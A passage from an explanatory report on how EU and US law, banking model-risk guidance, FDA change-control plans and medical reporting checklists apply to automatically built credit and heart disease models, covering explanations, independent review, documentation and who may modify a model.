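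Most of the explanations in earlier sections were for people who use a model, but the law also gives some rights to people assessed with one. Under Article 86 of the *EU AI Act*, a person significantly harmed by a high-risk system's output can ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The right to an explanation under the EU AI Act covers credit decisions but not most medical ones. It applies only to the uses listed in one annex, which include creditworthiness checks and emergency triage, whereas most medical AI counts as high-risk under a different annex, which covers regulated products.

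It is also unclear whether anyone can use the right yet. An online copy of *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026 as its starting date. The Digital Omnibus kept that date but postponed the rules that classify a system as high-risk, which the right depends on. In the meantime, borrowers can turn to the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that people subject to an automated credit assessment are entitled to an intelligible account of how the company used their data, and that a formula alone is not enough.

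US lenders have long had a more specific duty to give applicants the principal reasons when they refuse them credit. BankersOnline, a website for bank staff, quotes Regulation B, under which lenders cannot merely tell applicants that they "failed to achieve a qualifying score". The official interpretation by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) does not require a fixed number of reasons.

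With a traditional scorecard, a lender can use subtraction to find the reasons for rejecting an applicant. Suppose the applicant gets 30 points for payment history, 10 for time in their job and 25 for existing debt, while people who only just qualified averaged 45, 20 and 28. The shortfalls are 15, 10 and 3, so the principal reasons are payment history and time in the job. Regulators have long accepted this kind of comparison.

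An AutoML model that combines hundreds of decision trees has no such points to subtract. The lender can use Shapley values instead, but these depend on which other applicants the lender compares the person with, and another explanation method may rank the reasons differently. A lender that chooses its method after seeing the results could report the reasons it finds least awkward.

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB told lenders that they could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for their decisions. In a 2023 circular, it warned them against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form if that was not the real one. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025.

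The duty still applies. The National Consumer Law Center's *Federal Agency Interpretation* notes that the CFPB withdrew 67 documents at once without questioning their content. The *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau’s Official Staff Commentary on Regulation B*, as amended from 21 July 2026, still has a section on notifications. Lenders have therefore lost a clear statement of how the rule applies to complex models, but they have no new exemption for such models.

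### Independent review in US banks

For fifteen years, the main US guidance on banks' models was the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011), usually called SR 11-7. (The OCC, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, supervises national banks.) It covers three kinds of checking:

- conceptual soundness, meaning that the design, variables and data make sense for the purpose
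- ongoing monitoring, to see whether the model still works as customers and markets change
- outcomes analysis, which compares predictions with what happened.

Outcomes analysis includes back-testing, which checks a model against data from a period not used to develop it. The regulators wrote that good results on held-out data do not replace back-testing. If a bank builds a model on loans from 2023 to 2025, AutoML software can immediately give a test score on a randomly held-out fifth of those loans, but the bank has to wait for loans from 2026 to back-test the model.

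Suppose the model predicts that 40 of 1,000 new borrowers (4%) will default. If defaults are independent, the number of defaults has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1000 \times 0.04 \times 0.96} \approx 6.2$, so it should fall between 28 and 52 about 95% of the time. Sixty defaults would be a reason to investigate. In a recession many people default together, so the true range is wider. The bank also can't back-test its refusals, because it never learns whether the people it turned away would have repaid.

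The guidance called for reviewers who had not built the model, did not use it and had no stake in whether it was approved. They also needed technical skill and enough standing in the bank to get a model changed. The regulators were wary of relying on users to find faults, because people are less likely to challenge a result that benefits them. The experiments on trust in AutoML don't cover this kind of self-interest. A sales manager whose bonus depends on the number of loans may readily accept a lenient model, with or without an explanation.

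On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve replaced SR 11-7 with its *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new text, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, keeps the three kinds of checking but is shorter and looser.

| | 2011 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with less effort at small ones | Mainly those with over $30 billion in assets |
| Frequency of review | At least once a year | Depends on the model and its use |
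| Tests on held-out data | No substitute for back-testing | Tests during development count as one form of outcomes analysis |
| Independence | Reviewers generally separate from developers and users | Reviewers independent enough to be objective; rigour matters more than organisation |
| Overruling the model | Track each override and its results | Not mentioned |

Supervisors will not criticize a bank just for ignoring the new guidance, but they can still act if poor control of its models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

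Some of the changes suit AutoML. The old guidance expected a model's design to be based on published research and sound industry practice, which is hard to show for a pipeline chosen by automated search. The Federal Reserve now accepts that measuring interpretability, or comparing the model with others, may be more practical than examining the theory behind it. It also recognises that vendors may withhold code, data and methods. Banks should still understand how a vendor's model works and what data went into it, but the guidance gives them no way to make the vendor disclose this.

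The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents. If an agent based on a language model builds a credit model out of decision trees, the guidance appears to cover the trees but not the agent. The bank would have to check the model's predictions, but the guidance would not cover how the agent wrote its scoring code, where some of the worst errors in such systems have occurred. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC announced that the agencies would ask for information on banks' use of AI, including agents. The same bulletin rescinded the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

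### Medical devices that change after clearance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medical devices, including some software, can be sold. In 2021, it and its Canadian and British counterparts published ten nonbinding principles of good machine learning practice. Under these principles, developers should, for example, keep test patients separate from training patients, use data that represent the intended patients, and monitor how a model performs after release. Another principle concerns how well people and AI perform together, which the trials of explanations measured but a validation score does not.

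US law also gives software makers a reason to explain their models. Software that advises clinicians can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, the clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Software that analyses medical images can't qualify for this exemption.

Manufacturers often want to retrain a model after the FDA has cleared it, and a significant change normally needs a new application. Since 2022 the law has let them submit a predetermined change control plan with the original application. The plan describes the intended changes, how the manufacturer will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

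A manufacturer of a heart disease model might plan to retrain it every year on new patients, using the same 13 features. It would release an update only if the new version missed no more sick patients than the old one on 2,000 unused cases. Adding an electrocardiogram to the inputs, or removing the patient's sex from them at the request of Alice, the imagined physician, would fall outside this plan. The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, and it gives hospital staff no right to make them.

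### Checklists for medical research

Researchers who publish a prediction model face guidelines rather than laws. TRIPOD+AI, which Gary Collins and colleagues published in 2024, lists 27 items that a paper should report. The items include where the patients came from, how the researchers handled missing data, and every step of model building, including hyperparameter tuning. Papers should also report performance with confidence intervals and give enough detail for others to run the model on new patients and evaluate it.

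PROBAST+AI, published in 2025, helps readers judge a study. It has 16 questions about how researchers developed a model and 18 about how they evaluated it, covering the patients, predictors, outcome and analysis. For example, a reviewer would ask whether a predictor would be available when the model makes its prediction, and whether the evaluation accounted for overfitting. Such questions should have raised concern about the first sepsis model's use of antibiotic orders.

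A paper can fully satisfy TRIPOD+AI and still describe a useless model, because the checklist covers only reporting. But a complete report makes faults easier to find. Together, the two guidelines come closer than the AI Act to calling for an account of the search.

### A file for one automatically built model

Suppose a bank gives 20,000 past loans to AutoML software, which tries 200 candidates and returns a combination of decision trees. A company does the same with hospital records and wants to sell the resulting heart disease model. To meet the demands of the rules and guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic, each would need roughly the following besides the score:

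| Part of the file | Lending model | Heart disease model |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which loans it helps to decide | Which patients it is for, and at what point in their care |
| Data | Origin of the loans and how closely they resemble future ones | Origin of the patients, who was missing, and how doctors made the diagnoses |
| Search | What it tried, what it maximised and why the bank kept the winner | The same, with every tuning step |
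| Test | Results on later loans, next to those of a simpler model | Results on unused patients, preferably elsewhere, with confidence intervals and separate figures for groups |
| Explanation | How the bank finds the main reasons for a refusal, and evidence that they match the model | What the inputs mean and when the model is unreliable |
| Oversight | Who can overrule the model, and a record of each case | How a clinician can recognise and reject a bad prediction |
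| Changes | Who may alter the code, and a log of alterations | A plan for updates and the test each one must pass |
| Monitoring | Predicted and actual defaults | Missed cases and false alarms at each hospital |

The device company would send much of this to the FDA. A US bank would keep its file for examiners, and a European provider would keep one for the authorities.

AutoML software could fill in most of the row on the search and part of the row on testing. People have to supply the rest. The software can record that it maximised accuracy, but only the bank can explain why that was the right goal when a bad loan costs more than a lost customer. Tools that generate compliance documents save work, but they could also produce a confidently worded justification for a choice that nobody considered.

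### Who may change the model

The rules and users' requests differ most over modification. AutoML users ask to edit a model or steer the search whenever they see a reason to, but the rules vary widely across the three kinds of change described in the previous section.

Of the changes people can make to a model or its output, adjusting a single prediction is the least restricted. The AI Act requires that people overseeing a system can reject its output. Under the 2011 guidance, US banks could also overrule their models, but they had to record why and check whether the results were better. If overruling a model regularly improved decisions, the Federal Reserve and OCC took this as a sign that the model needed rebuilding. Unfortunately, the new guidance no longer mentions this sensible use of human changes.

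Editing a model in use is much harder. Under SR 11-7, only approved people could alter a model's code, and the bank had to log every change. In the EU, a hospital that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties. The definition of substantial modification reproduced by Osborne Clarke covers changes to the system's intended purpose and unplanned changes that affect whether it meets the Act's requirements. A physician who redraws the curve for age could therefore make the hospital the model's legal provider.

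The rules largely leave people free to steer the search for a model before release, provided that the developers document their choices and test the result. A physician who wants fewer missed cases, or only readable models, should therefore get involved before the search begins.

Under these restrictions, a physician who corrects the asthma term in a pneumonia model needs approval, and patients are subject to the uncorrected model until approval comes. But the same requirement would also delay someone who removes a medically sound feature.

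### Evidence that the rules improve models

There is very little evidence that these rules work. The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems haven't taken effect, and the agencies that wrote the 2026 banking guidance based it on supervisory experience and industry comments, not on any measurement of whether the old guidance had made models more accurate or prevented losses.

The research guidelines have been studied more, and the results are discouraging. Amir Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues compared 70 papers from leading medical journals, published before and after the original TRIPOD checklist of 2015. The papers reported 74% of the recommended items before and 76% after, a difference that could be due to chance. Constanza Andaur Navarro and colleagues later applied the original PROBAST to 171 analyses of machine-learning models and rated 148 (87%) at high risk of bias. Researchers can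 ignore a checklist unless a journal enforces it, so these results don't show that binding rules would also fail.

Regulators expect the new banking guidance to matter mainly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, so they could compare banks just above that size with banks just below it. If the larger banks' default forecasts hold up better over the next few years, that would be some evidence that the extra checking works, although the difference could also arise because banks of different sizes lend to different customers.
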